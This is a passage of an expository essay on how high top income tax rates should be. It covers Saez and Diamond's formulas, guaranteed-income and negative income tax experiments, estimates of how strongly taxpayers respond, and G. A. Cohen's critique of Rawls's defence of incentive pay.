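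High incomes closely follow a Pareto distribution, in which the average income above any threshold is a fixed multiple of the threshold. The value of *a* and the best rate are therefore much the same wherever the top bracket begins. Saez (2001), in *Using Elasticities to Derive Optimal Income Tax Rates*, found a multiple of about 2 for American wages in 1992 and 1993. This makes *a* equal to 2 and, with an elasticity of 0.25, gives a top rate of 67 per cent.

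Saez used the same data to answer a well-known argument against taxing the very top. In the 1970s, Efraim Sadka and Jesus Seade proved that the last dollar of the highest earner should be free of tax, because nobody earns more, so a tax on that dollar would raise nothing from anyone else. In the formula, *z*ₘ equals *z** at that income and *a* is infinite. But if the second-highest earner makes half as much as the highest, *a* falls to 2 at the second-highest income. Saez found that the multiple was still around 2 at $30 million. The proof therefore has no practical importance, especially since a government setting next year's rates does not know what the highest income will be.

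Diamond and Saez reached a top tax rate of 73 per cent without adopting the maximin criterion. They argued that a utilitarian can almost ignore what an extra dollar is worth to the richest taxpayers. In 2007 the top 1 per cent had an average income of $1,364,000, and the median family had $52,700. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, it is worth only 3.9 per cent as much to the average person at the top as to the median family, and counting that value lowers the best rate by about one percentage point. Utilitarians and Rawlsians can therefore agree about taxing the highest incomes. They disagree mostly about how much to tax ordinary ones.

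The 73 per cent figure assumes that nobody leaves the country. If *m* is the elasticity of the number of resident top earners, measured in the same way as *e*, Piketty and Saez give the best rate as 1/(1 + *ae* + *m*). An *m* of 0.25 would lower it from 73 to 62 per cent. Migration limits the rate more in a town than in a large country, and would not limit it at all if all countries set their taxes together.

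### When the worst-off have jobs

Rawls's worst-off group takes part in the economy, unlike the people with no earnings in the simplest case. Its members pay the tax as well as receive the grant, so the best tax rate for them is lower than for people with no earnings. *Tax Salience* proves that, in its model, a slight cut from the rate that raises the most revenue makes everyone better off.

Piketty and Saez's general formula gives the best flat tax rate for worst-off people who have earnings if *g* stands for their earnings as a share of the average. When the median is 70 per cent of the average, someone on half the median, one of Rawls's markers of the worst-off, earns 35 per cent of the average. With an elasticity of 0.5, the best flat rate for that person is 0.65/(0.65 + 0.5), or 57 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for someone with no earnings.

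This calculation measures how well off people are by their welfare, so it counts the extra leisure of those who work less because of the tax. If the worst-off respond to taxes like everyone else and only their income counts, the best rate falls by several percentage points, to 49 per cent. Rawls's proposal to add leisure to the index of primary goods would bring his answer closer to the economists'.

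The choice of who counts as worst-off can also change how a government should treat low wages. Diamond and Saez's appendix, *Derivations of Optimal Tax Formulas* (2011), gives an example in which an extra dollar for people without work counts three times as much as a dollar of public money. The government should then give them a large grant and withdraw 80 cents of it for each dollar that low earners make. Many low earners, however, can decide whether to take a job but have little control over their hours. If a dollar in their hands is worth more than a dollar of public money, the government should subsidise their wages, because the subsidy makes them better off and draws more people into work. A Rawlsian whose worst-off group is unskilled full-time workers therefore has reason to support wage subsidies, while one who gives priority to people without jobs has reason to spend the money on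 a larger grant.

### When top earners add more or less than they receive

The top-rate formula also assumes that a surgeon who works less harms a porter only by paying less tax. But a hospital that carries out fewer operations needs fewer porters, which may lower their wages. Where able people's work raises the wages of the worst-off, a high tax harms the worst-off more, so the best rate is lower. By contrast, an engineer who automates a warehouse may reduce the wages of the people who pack boxes there. The worst-off then lose less if a higher tax leads her to work less, so the best rate is higher.

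Innovation usually lowers the best tax rate. An inventor rarely collects the full value of an invention, since customers get some of it through better or cheaper products and other inventors build on the idea. If a tax discourages her from developing it, all of them lose something that her tax bill doesn't show.

A chief executive can win a raise by gaining influence over the committee that sets executive pay, without producing anything more. The money comes from shareholders, customers or other employees. A high tax rate makes this kind of bargaining less rewarding, so part of the resulting fall in top incomes is a gain to other people.

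Piketty and Saez deal with both kinds of case by letting pay differ from what a person adds to output. Suppose top earners receive a fixed fraction *k* of what they add. When they give up a dollar of pay by working less, output falls by 1/*k* dollars. The government loses *τ* in tax, and other people lose 1/*k* − 1. Adding this second loss to the earlier condition gives

*τ* = [1 − *ae*(1/*k* − 1)]/(1 + *ae*)

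The table uses Diamond and Saez's values for *a* and *e*.

| Top earners' pay as a share of what they add | Best top rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 45% |
| 80% | 66% |
| 100% | 73% |
| 125% | 78% |
| 200% | 86% |

If top earners respond to a tax cut only by bargaining harder, the best tax rate on them reaches 100 per cent, because a higher tax does not reduce output. But Casey Rothschild and Florian Scheuer found that low taxes can help when people who bargain this way take money only from one another, because low taxes draw in so much effort that the activity becomes crowded and newcomers stay away.

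The choice of *k* matters at least as much as the elasticity. Doubling *e* to 0.5 lowers the top rate from 73 to 57 per cent, while assuming instead that top earners collect half of what they add lowers it to 45 per cent. Piketty and Saez admitted that there was little evidence about which case is more common, and the answer probably differs between scientific research and corporate management.

The calculation also treats every dollar that other people gain or lose as one the government can pass on to the worst-off. This is a strong assumption for a Rawlsian. A new drug may mainly benefit people who can afford it, and a smaller bonus for an executive may mainly benefit shareholders. Innovation justifies a lower top rate under the difference principle only to the extent that its benefits reach the worst-off through prices, wages or taxes.

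### Insurance over a lifetime

Mirrlees's model has a single period in which everyone knows their own ability. Kindermann and Krueger (2022), in *High Marginal Tax Rates on the Top 1 Percent*, simulated households over their whole lives as they work, save and face wage changes they cannot insure against. A few households become extremely productive for a time, like a successful entrepreneur or sports star.

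In this model, the best tax rate on the top 1 per cent is 79 per cent, and the rate that collects the most from them is 87 per cent. Both are higher than Diamond and Saez's 73 per cent, even though the 79 per cent rate takes the welfare of top earners into account. People whose high wages may not last, and who have not yet built up a fortune, keep working hard under a heavy tax because it leaves them with less money than they want. The tax therefore raises a lot of revenue, which pays for lower taxes on everyone else.

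Kindermann and Krueger's measure of welfare separates this insurance from redistribution between people who start life with different prospects, and they found that most of the benefit came from insurance against never reaching the top 1 per cent. A young person unsure how her career will turn out could support the tax for purely selfish reasons, much as Harsanyi's chooser behind the veil would. The argument does not depend on giving priority to the worst-off, and it applies less to someone who already knows that her prospects are poor.

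Kindermann and Krueger did not claim that every realistic model would support such high rates. Their model treats very high wages as largely a matter of luck, which a tax cannot discourage. In a model by Alejandro Badel, Mark Huggett and Wenlan Luo, people instead choose how much to invest in their skills. High taxes then reduce the skills people acquire over their working lives, and the rate that raises the most revenue from top earners is about 15 percentage points lower than in a comparable model with fixed skills. So lifetime insurance is a stronger reason to tax a pop star's sudden success than to tax a surgeon's salary, which is partly a return on years of training.

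## How much people change their effort

All of these tax rates depend on how strongly people respond to money. People who warn that redistribution reduces effort often fail to distinguish two claims, either of which could be true without the other. One is that people who receive support work less because they need the wages less. The other is that people who pay for it work less because they keep less of what they earn.

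Economists divide each response into two parts. The income effect is the change in work that comes from being richer or poorer when an hour of work pays the same as before. The substitution effect is the change that comes from an hour of work paying more or less when the person is just as well off as before. Unconditional cash has only an income effect on recipients. If the payment shrinks as they earn more, a substitution effect also discourages work.

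For taxpayers, the two effects work in opposite directions. Suppose a consultant charges $100 an hour and works 40 hours a week, and her tax rate rises from 30 to 50 per cent. She may work more, because she would now need 56 hours to still take home $2,800 a week. But she also has a reason to work less, since an hour off now means giving up only $50 instead of $70. Theory alone can't establish which effect is larger.

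### A thousand dollars a month

The most thorough recent test of the claim about recipients ran in Texas and Illinois from November 2020 to October 2023. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 whose household incomes averaged about $29,900 before the trial. Of these, 1,000 chosen at random received $1,000 a month for three years, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. Recipients did not have to work or look for work, and they kept the full payment however much they earned.

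The table shows the results in the revision of January 2026. Incomes are annual and leave out the payments themselves.

| Measure | People given $50 | Effect of the larger payment |
|---|---|---|
| Employed, from surveys | 74% | −2.3 points |
| Employed, from state records | 61% | −6.6 points |
| Employed, both sources combined | 63% | −4.1 points |
| Participant's hours per week | 30.3 | −1.3 |
| Participant's and partner's hours per week | 40.7 | −2.5 |
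| Participant's income | $33,500 | −$1,800 |
| Household income | $48,200 | −$3,200 |

These figures differ between versions of the paper. In the original version of July 2024, individual income fell by about $1,500 a year and participation by 2.0 points, while a later revision gave falls of about $2,000 and 3.9 points. The household figure is the roughest. Participants' own answers implied a fall of $4,300, which Vivalt and colleagues scaled down because people seemed to report income less accurately when they gave one total than when they listed it source by source.

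By the adjusted figure, households earned 28 cents less for each extra dollar they received. About half of the lost hours were the partner's, so a trial that measured only the person who got the money would have missed much of the response. Most of the response came from people leaving their main job or staying out of work longer, not from people cutting a few hours or dropping a second job. Many low-paid jobs don't let people choose their hours.

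On average, recipients did not use the time to find better jobs, retrain or start businesses, although supporters of cash payments often hope they will. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out a rise in hourly wages of more than 58 cents, and they found no clear effect on degrees or new businesses. The largest increase was in leisure. Recipients were happier in the first year, but not in the second or third.

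The averages combine very different responses to the money. *Key Findings*, a report by OpenResearch, which ran the study, describes how the money let a father called Nathan halve his 50-hour week to spend time with his four-year-old son. Lisa used it to take a lower-paid job in a new field, and two years later she was earning close to six figures. There were too few cases like Lisa's to raise average wages.

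Single parents who received cash worked 2.8 hours a week less than single parents in the comparison group. People under 30 worked 1.8 hours less, while those over 30 barely changed their hours. The households with the highest starting incomes cut the couple's joint hours by 3.7 a week, compared with 2.1 for the lowest-income households. OpenResearch treats these differences as exploratory because none is statistically reliable after adjusting for the number of comparisons. If the pattern by income is real, cash would reduce work least among the people the difference principle puts first.

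Recipients worked less, but their households still had more money than the comparison households. In the third year, they had about $57,700 including the payments, compared with about $51,600. The government would also lose little tax revenue from the reduction in work, because people on low incomes pay little tax on their wages. Vivalt and colleagues estimate the loss at about 4 cents for each dollar paid out.

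Pathways to Work, a US government review of employment programmes, rates the trial's findings as high quality. It reports that in the eleventh quarter, near the end of the payments, state records showed recipients were 7.0 percentage points less likely than the control group to have a job and earned $1,141 less over the three months. At an annual rate, that loss is more than twice the average in the January 2026 revision. A single quarter is a noisy measure, but the effects did grow over most of the trial. After the payments stopped, the gap narrowed and was no longer statistically significant.

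### A hundred and twenty-two pilots

Most other American trials have been smaller and of lower quality. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counted 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to about 41,000 people. Only 30 both assigned payments at random and published results on employment. Across those 30, the payments raised employment by 0.8 percentage points on average, but the effects ranged from a fall of 18.9 points to a rise of 20.0.

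A spread that wide mostly reflects chance. Half of the 30 pilots had 151 recipients or fewer, and on average they lost track of 37 per cent of their participants. In the four with at least 500 recipients, the average effect was a fall of 3.2 points. Corinth and Mayhew work at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, but sorting the pilots by size is sensible whatever result one hopes for. It doesn't remove every problem, since the largest pilot, in Los Angeles, lost 55 per cent of its sample.

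The Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income and has funded pilots, concluded the opposite, that cash strengthens employment. Its review, *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), covers more than 40 pilots and draws on randomised trials, but also on weaker designs and participants' own accounts.

The Texas and Illinois trial shows why a comparison group matters. Employment among recipients rose from 58 to 72 per cent between enrolment and the end of the programme, but it also rose from 59 to 74 per cent among people who got only $50 a month. Nearly everyone's chances of finding work improved as the economy recovered from the pandemic. None of the 30 randomised pilots finished before the pandemic began, so even the good ones reflect an unusual labour market.

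### The negative income tax experiments

Half a century earlier, governments had tested a different kind of guarantee, the negative income tax. It gives a family with no earnings a fixed benefit, which shrinks as the family earns more. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, a parent who takes a $10-an-hour job gains only $5 an hour. The income and substitution effects then both discourage work, so one would expect a larger response than in the recent trials.

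Widerquist (2024), in *The Negative Income Tax Experiments of the 1970s*, counts five negative income tax experiments in the United States and Canada between 1968 and 1980. For decades, economists usually said that most of them had reduced work only slightly, and that the combined Seattle and Denver experiment had also broken up marriages. The claim about marriages did much to turn Congress against the policy.

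In *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments*, Chris Riddell and W. Craig Riddell (2025) reject both halves of that summary for two-parent families. They found "far greater labor supply responses than the current consensus" in New Jersey, Denver and Manitoba. The results from Gary, Indiana, and Seattle cannot be trusted because the families assigned to the programme differed too much from the comparison families at the start, and the rise in separations came entirely from Seattle.

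Some of the difference comes from data that earlier researchers had thrown away or never had. Dolan (2026) reports in *Newly unearthed records rewrite the history of North America's basic income experiments* that the original New Jersey analysis dropped about half of the 1,357 families, including couples who separated or missed interviews. The Canadian government closed the Manitoba experiment without paying for any analysis, and the Riddells used paper records from a Winnipeg archive to enlarge the sample by 65 per cent, to 821 couples. Those records also showed happier marriages and more work done at home.

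The larger responses do not carry over to unconditional cash, which doesn't change the reward for an extra hour of work. In Denver and Manitoba, single mothers who were already on welfare worked more under the negative income tax, because ordinary welfare took back even more of what they earned. A guaranteed income can therefore raise or lower work, depending on what it replaces.

### What three years of payments leave open

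Recipients in Texas and Illinois knew that the money would stop. Someone who expects to need a job again in three years has a reason to keep the one she has, so a permanent payment might reduce work more. But recipients saved almost nothing, which suggests that many of them treated the payment much as they would have treated a permanent one. Under economists' standard assumptions, they would have saved about 90 per cent of a temporary payment like this and spent only about $95 more a month.

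Studies of other kinds of unearned income have found a wide range of effects on work. Corinth and Mayhew cite a study of American lottery winners, who cut their earnings by 52 cents for each extra dollar. Lottery winners tend to be older and richer than the people in the trial. Alaska pays every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund. One study found that the dividend had no effect on employment, while another found a moderate reduction. The dividend is permanent, but it was only $1,606 in 2019.

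The trial paid a thousand people spread over 19 counties, too few to change wages, prices or their neighbours' attitudes to work. If every poor household received the money, employers might have to pay more to fill bad jobs, which would help the people who stayed in them. It might also become more normal to live without a job, and then people would work less than the trial suggests. Donors supplied the money, so the trial also didn't test whether people would work less if they were taxed to fund the payments.

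The most serious gap concerns later careers. Each household received $34,200 more than a comparison household over the three years and gave up about $9,600 in earnings, for a net gain of $24,600. If lost experience then lowered the household's earnings by $820 a year for 30 years, that would erase the gain, ignoring interest. An $820 loss is only about a quarter of the yearly loss during the trial. The narrowing gap after the payments ended is a good sign, but ruling out a loss that small will take years of follow-up.

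### Three ways to report less income

To study high earners, researchers mostly use tax returns from before and after a reform. They compare people whose tax rate changed a lot with people whose rate changed little, and express the result as an elasticity. A review by Emmanuel Saez, Joel Slemrod and Seth Giertz, *The Elasticity of Taxable Income with Respect to Marginal Tax Rates* (2012), puts the best estimates between 0.12 and 0.40. Diamond and Saez's 0.25 is close to the middle of that range.

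Reported income can fall without people working less. Thomas Piketty, Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva divide the elasticity into three parts in *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes* (2014). A surgeon who faces a higher tax may work less by performing fewer operations. She may instead take her fees through a company that pays a lower rate, which only relabels the income. An executive may stop bargaining with the board for a raise.

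Piketty and colleagues compared 18 rich countries since the 1960s. The top 1 per cent's share of income rose most where governments cut top tax rates most, which implies a total elasticity of about 0.5. But those countries did not grow noticeably faster, as they should have if the rich were producing that much more. They concluded that real work accounts for at most 0.2 of the 0.5. If bargaining accounts for all the rest, the best top rate rises from 57 to 83 per cent.

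The argument about growth is suggestive at best, because a modest effect would be easy to miss among 18 countries and half a century of other changes. The evidence on executives is more direct, though it covers only some top earners. When top tax rates were low, executives' pay rose more with profits they had not caused, such as those from an industry-wide boom.

Timing can also make a response look larger than it is. Austan Goolsbee (2000), in *What Happens When You Tax the Rich?*, studied American executives around the 1993 tax increase. Their taxable pay fell so sharply that the elasticity seemed to exceed 1, but much of the fall came from executives who had cashed in stock options before the new rate took effect. After the first year, the elasticity was at most 0.4 and probably much closer to zero.

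### The case for larger responses

Alan Reynolds of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks 0.25 is far too low. In *Optimal Top Tax Rates* (2019), he objects that the figure describes taxpayers in general, while a top rate applies only to people with unusual freedom to change what they earn and how they report it. Saez's own earlier paper with Jonathan Gruber, *The Elasticity of Taxable Income* (2002), gives Reynolds some support. It found an elasticity of 0.4 overall but 0.57 for people with incomes above $100,000.

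Karel Mertens and José Luis Montiel Olea found much larger responses in *Marginal Tax Rates and Income* (2018). They used American tax changes between 1946 and 2012 that were not simply reactions to the state of the economy, and estimated an elasticity of about 1.2, with a higher figure for the top 1 per cent. Output also rose and unemployment fell after tax cuts, so relabelling cannot explain all of the response. Their method can detect economy-wide effects that a comparison between taxpayers would miss. But it depends on a small number of reforms, and they follow the economy for only a few years after each, when shifts in the timing of income matter most.

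High earners can also leave the country. *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, by Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Stantcheva (2016), tracked the most successful inventors across borders. When the share of income they could keep after tax in a country rose by 1 per cent, the number of foreign inventors there rose by about 1 per cent, but the number of domestic inventors rose by only 0.03 per cent. Most top inventors live in the country they come from, so the overall loss from a higher tax rate would usually be small.

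Moving is easier within a country. Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu, in *Behavioral Responses to State Income Taxation of High Earners* (2024), studied California's 2012 increase in its top tax rates of up to three percentage points. An extra 0.8 per cent of the people in the top bracket left the following year. Those who stayed reported much less income, and the two responses together cost the state 45 per cent of the revenue expected from the increase in the first year. California still gained revenue, though partly at the expense of the federal government, which taxes the same income.

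High taxes may also discourage invention. Akcigit, Stantcheva and two colleagues found in *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* (2022) that American states which raised taxes ended up with fewer patents and fewer inventors, partly because inventors moved to other states. Alex Bell and colleagues, in *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?* (2019), doubt that lower taxes would lead many more people to become inventors. The financial rewards go mostly to a few stars, who would still be rich under a higher tax, and children are far more likely to become inventors if they grow up around inventors.

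Career choice is the hardest response to measure. Comparisons of surgeons before and after a tax reform miss the students who decided at eighteen that medicine wasn't worth ten years of training. Comparisons between taxpayers can also understate the response if high taxes change norms. If very large salaries come to seem greedy, boards may pay everyone at the top less, including people whose own tax rate did not change.

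### How large a response would hurt the worst-off

Recipients would lose money from a transfer only if they cut their earnings by more than a dollar for each dollar they received. Recipients in the trial cut theirs by 28 cents, or 38 cents before adjustment, and even the lottery winners cut theirs by only 52 cents. Counting leisure as a primary good, as Rawls proposed, would make the transfer look even better, because recipients chose the free time over the wages. Only lasting damage to their careers, or harm to poor people outside the programme, could reverse the result.

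High earners could reverse it more easily. Suppose the American government slightly raises the top rate of 42.5 per cent used in Diamond and Saez's calculation and gives the proceeds to poor households. The table shows what happens to one dollar that the increase would raise if top earners did not respond. It applies the trial's results to recipients, so each dollar paid out costs $1.04 and reduces their earnings by 28 cents.

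| Elasticity of top earnings | Revenue left after top earners respond | Paid to poor households | Change in their income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 72 cents | 70 cents | +50 cents |
| 0.5 | 45 cents | 43 cents | +31 cents |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | −33 cents | −32 cents | −23 cents |

Most estimates of the elasticity from tax returns are well below the break-even point of 0.9, but Mertens and Montiel Olea's is above it. The break-even point falls as the tax rises. At a top rate of 60 per cent, a further increase would raise no more revenue if the elasticity were 0.44, and Gruber and Saez's estimate for high incomes is higher than that.

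The break-even point would be higher if top earners responded mainly by bargaining less, and lower if they responded by performing fewer operations or inventing less. If the elasticity is 1.2, the difference principle requires the government to cut the top rate, because the worst-off would then receive more.

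## Whether the able may justly ask for more

Economists who work out the best tax rate for top earners take as given how those earners respond to taxes. In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (1991) pointed out that top earners could choose to respond differently, and argued that anyone who sincerely accepted the difference principle would.

His example was a British budget. In March 1988 the chancellor, Nigel Lawson, cut the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 per cent. One defence of the cut runs as follows:

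1. Economic inequalities are justified when they make the worst-off materially better off.
2. When the top rate is 40 per cent, talented rich people produce more than they do at 60 per cent, and the worst-off are better off as a result.
3. The top rate should therefore not go back up to 60 per cent.

Cohen accepted the first premise, which is close to the difference principle. Economists dispute the second, but he asked instead who makes it true. He left aside rewards for investing capital and considered only people who produce a lot by using their skills. His criticism therefore applies equally to a socialist economy that pays market wages.

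### What the rich would have to tell the poor

Cohen compared this defence with an argument for paying a ransom. The argument is that children should be with their parents, and a kidnapper will not return a child unless the parents pay him, so the parents should pay. A police officer can decently give the parents this argument. If the kidnapper gives it, the premises are still true, but he himself makes the second one true, and the parents can ask him why he does.

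Cohen turned the comparison into what he called the interpersonal test. An argument for a policy passes if any member of society could use it to justify the policy to any other member. Suppose well-paid managers tell a group of cleaners and unemployed people that policy should help the worst-off, that managers will work less if the tax goes up, and that the tax should therefore stay low. A cleaner can ask why they would work less, since they could work as hard as before, pay the higher tax, and still be much better off than she is. They cannot answer that the inequality is necessary to help her, because it is their own choice to work less at the higher tax that makes it necessary.

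Cohen objected that this defence treats high earners as outsiders whose behaviour everyone else must plan around, as British governments in Harold Wilson's time had to placate bankers in Zurich. He noticed that British academics who wanted higher salaries tended to warn that "academics" would go abroad, when many of them meant themselves. He did not, however, think that high earners were as bad as kidnappers.

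The managers could answer that they deserve the money, or that they own their labour and are free to set its price. Cohen rejected both claims but admitted that his test does not refute them. Rawls rejected them too, so he cannot use either to defend incentive payments.

### Whether they can't or won't

A kidnapper could let the child go, but the managers might be unable to work as hard at a tax rate of 60 per cent. Cohen thought an executive who needs expensive holidays to keep going could still afford them at the higher rate. She might also be unable to summon the energy without the prospect of more money, which he put down to habit and to a belief that hard work entitles her to high pay. Habits can change, and a defence of inequality presented as not relying on entitlement can't rely on people's belief in entitlement.

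At a seminar after the lectures, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler objected that people can't always summon motives at will. A runner, for example, may need a competitor to reach his best time. Cohen conceded he had not shown that a large society could keep up its effort without unequal rewards. He added that the runner is not running for money, which suggests that the wish to excel can replace some financial incentives. This is still the least secure part of his case. Tax research can show that surgeons perform fewer operations when they keep less of their fees, but not whether they could have brought themselves to perform as many.

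A manager might also say that her own choice makes almost no difference to the poor. Cohen replied that a member of a large gang of kidnappers could say the same.

He distinguished three situations that a high earner might be in:

| Situation | If the tax rises to 60% | If she worked as hard as before | Cohen's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | She works less | She would still be much better off than most people | She cannot justify working less |
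| Bluff | She works as hard as before, whatever she said | She would still be much better off than most people | The factual premise is false |
| Special burden | She works less | She would be worse off than other people | The extra pay is fair |

Cohen's objection applies only to the standard situation. He exempted extra pay for exhausting or unpleasant work because a fair comparison of how well off people are includes their work as well as their pay. An overworked surgeon whose life would be miserable without her high salary is not better off than other people overall. He also did not object to incentives that create no inequality, such as measures that make it worthwhile for someone on benefits to take a job. He was confident that few high earners bear a special burden, since their jobs are usually more satisfying than ordinary ones, but he offered no figures.

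### The strict and the lax reading

Rawls permits inequalities that are necessary to benefit the worst-off. Cohen distinguished two readings of "necessary". The strict reading permits an inequality only if the worst-off would do worse without it, whatever the able were willing to do. The lax reading also permits inequalities that are necessary only because the able refuse to do their work for less.

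Suppose a doctor can get a hospital post at £40,000 a year, while £15,000 would cover what he needs to do the job and compensate him for its burdens. If he will not take it for less than £40,000, and the worst-off are better off with him than without him, the lax reading permits the full salary. The strict reading does not, because he could take the post for £15,000 and leave £25,000 for other people. On the lax reading, the doctor's insistence on a higher salary can make that salary just, as long as the worst-off still gain from his being hired.

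Cohen argued that people who accepted the difference principle would follow the strict reading and would not need the payment. Rawls had described a just society as one whose members act on its principles in their daily lives, not only when they vote. He also compared the difference principle to family life, where people do not want to gain unless the rest of the family gains too. Cohen tested this comparison with an example of two brothers in New York, whose welfare levels are 6 and 5. In Chicago they would have 10 and 6, and in Boston 8 and 7. The better-off brother might propose Chicago, where his brother would gain a little, but the difference principle selects Boston. If the brothers could share freely, they could have 8 each in Chicago, and only the better-off brother's unwillingness to share would prevent this.

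In his Gifford lecture *Justice Incentives and Selfishness*, Cohen pointed out a change in Rawls's wording. In a 1957 essay, Rawls wrote that people might regard unequal rewards as "concessions to human nature", but he left the phrase out of a nearly identical passage in *A Theory of Justice*. Cohen thought the earlier version came closer to admitting that such rewards accommodate selfishness.

Cohen thought that if able people really would work much less for lower pay, it would be reckless for governments to refuse them higher pay, just as it may be reckless to refuse to pay a kidnapper. He accepted the lax reading as a rule for limiting damage in an unjust society. He and Rawls could therefore recommend the same tax rates and still disagree about whether a society that needs them is fully just. A doctor who believes in the difference principle has to take a side in that dispute when deciding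 what salary to ask for.

### When everyone gains from inequality

A defender of incentives can reply that unequal rewards may leave everyone better off than equality would. In the earlier table, moving from A, where everyone has 10, to B (14, 18, 28) is a Pareto improvement, and calling that unjust seems perverse.

Narveson (2012), in *Cohen on Rawls on Incentives and Equality*, asks why people could not share the extra output equally. If everyone worked as they do under B and shared the proceeds equally, each person would have 20, the average under B. This would also be a Pareto improvement on A, and the worst-off would have 6 more than under B. The Pareto argument therefore shows that B is better than equality at 10, but not that it is better than equality at 20. If nobody's work is especially burdensome, equality at 20 is unavailable only because the best-off group will not do for 20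 the work it does for 28.

This reply also weakens Rawls's argument from self-respect. The philosopher Joshua Cohen argued that a guaranteed minimum gives the worst-off too little recognition, because they know they could do better if the better-off gave up some of their advantages. G. A. Cohen observed that the worst-off also know this under the lax reading of the difference principle. The people with 14 under B could have up to 20 if the able were willing to work for equal pay.

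In a 1995 article on the Pareto argument, G. A. Cohen added that its two steps conflict. The first step is to start from equality because people's talents are a matter of luck, and the second justifies giving the talented more because of what those talents enable them to produce. He thought that if luck is a good reason to start from equality, it is also a reason not to leave it. *Incentives, structures and ethos* (Leary, 2022), a thesis, describes Cohen's concern as a clash between incentives for the talented and the idea that people should receive full redress for bad luck.

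Cohen's second objection is strong only against someone who believes that unequal luck is unjust in itself, and Rawls could deny that he ever believed this. People do not deserve equal shares just because nobody deserves a larger one. In Rawls's view, people have no claim to particular shares before they agree on fair rules, and the rules may then use differences in talent for everyone's benefit.

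His first objection does not need that belief, because it concerns only what the able could do if they chose. It still doesn't follow that anyone should prefer A to B when these are the only options. Narveson quotes a passage from Cohen's later book, *Rescuing Justice and Equality*, that treats such a Pareto improvement as possibly sound policy that does nothing for justice. Cohen would usually have accepted B on those terms, though he thought people might sometimes refuse a gain rather than give in to an unjust demand, as strikers do when they hold out longer than their wages can justify.

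### A principle for institutions only

The usual defence of Rawls is that the difference principle applies to the basic structure, the main institutions that he made the subject of justice. On this view, a doctor who pays his taxes and supports just laws has done what the principle requires and may take the best salary he can get. *Rescuing Justice and Equality* argues against this defence in a chapter that largely reprints a 1997 article, according to Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (3)* (2009).

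Cohen first replied that the defence contradicts what Rawls wrote about acting on the principles of justice in daily life. Rawls could withdraw those remarks, but he would then have to give up the claim that his society achieves fraternity.

Cohen's main reply was a dilemma about what the basic structure includes. Rawls singled it out because it affects people's lives so deeply. If it consists only of legally enforced institutions, limiting justice to it is arbitrary, because customs and families affect people's lives just as deeply. A country's laws may treat husbands and wives identically while custom leaves wives with nearly all the housework. If the basic structure includes families and customs, it also includes personal choices, since a custom consists of what people habitually choose to do. In the Gifford Lectures, Cohen credited feminists with this insight. But he disagreed with Susan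 Okin, who thought Rawls could simply add the family to the basic structure. Cohen argued that Rawls could not do so and still exempt the choices people make within the family.

An essay in New Left Review instead defends the limit by arguing that nobody can escape a society's basic political and economic arrangements, while people remain free to choose how to act within them. This is a good reason to hold laws to a special standard, because the state owes a justification to the people it coerces. But a free choice can still be unjust. For example, a landlord who turns away tenants because of their race wrongs them even if the law allows it.

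The defence is therefore sound as an account of what legislators should do. They have to set taxes for the people they govern, and Cohen agreed that they should take into account those people's unwillingness to work for less. But the defence does not show that this unwillingness is just.

*Publicity, reciprocity, and incentives* (2019) offers a more limited defence, arguing that some duties of justice depend on reciprocity and that talented people who accept market wages do not commit an unconditionally wrong kind of exploitation. A surgeon who would accept a lower salary if others in her position did the same may then have no duty to go first. Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (1)* (2009) raises a similar worry, that it might be too much to ask one talented person to sacrifice a lot while others in the same position earn high rewards.

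That is a reasonable excuse for a surgeon in Britain or the United States today, but not in the society Rawls described, where everyone accepts the principles of justice and can count on others to act on them. If her colleagues all took modest salaries, she would not be making the sacrifice alone. Cohen insisted that he was describing that kind of society, not one in which every talented person has to be a moral hero.

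### Whether anyone could check

Cohen's alternative to the lax reading was an ethos of justice, a shared disposition to let the principles guide economic choices as well as votes. Citizens would grow up with habits of restraint, much as most people learn not to jump a queue, so they would not have to think about the poor whenever they discussed a salary.

The philosopher Andrew Williams objected in 1998 that such an ethos could not be public. People who live under a principle of justice should be able to find out what it requires of them and whether others are complying. They can do this with a tax law, but to judge whether a surgeon is asking for too much, they would have to know how tiring she finds her work, what she would otherwise have done, and how far she may favour her own interests. Two surgeons with the same salary could differ in all these respects without anyone else knowing.

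Cohen answered in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* that justice does not need so much precision. During the Second World War, people in Britain expected one another to sacrifice for the war effort, though nobody could say exactly how much each person owed. The expectation still influenced behaviour, and some people clearly failed to meet it.

*Gender, Social Justice and Publicity* argues that supporters of an ethos could also restate it to meet Williams's requirements. A profession could, for example, adopt a rule that no member accepts more than three times the average wage unless the job is unusually dangerous or exhausting. The rule would be crude, but people could check whether members followed it. The article treats this as only a partial victory for Cohen, because Rawlsians could adopt such rules themselves.

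Rawls's supporters also have to be careful with Williams's objection, because citizens cannot easily check whether a tax system satisfies the difference principle either. If citizens can accept that uncertainty, they can accept some uncertainty about one another's salaries.

Williams's objection is stronger when people want to blame or penalise someone. Colleagues who cannot tell a greedy surgeon from an exhausted one should hesitate before accusing either. But each surgeon knows far more about her own reasons than they do, so she can still ask whether she needs the money, even without public evidence.

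### Some extra weight for one's own life

Scheffler argued in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) that morality lets people give their own interests more weight than an impartial observer would. He called this permission an agent-centred prerogative. A doctor could use it to reply that he cares about the worst-off but does not have to devote his whole life to them.

Cohen agreed that only an extreme moralist would deny people such a right, but he argued that a modest right to favour oneself could not justify the contrast between luxury and want in the Britain of 1988. A society that followed Rawls's principles would be much less unequal, so he needed a different argument against Rawls. He argued that this right and the lax reading of Rawls's principle set different limits on what people may keep.

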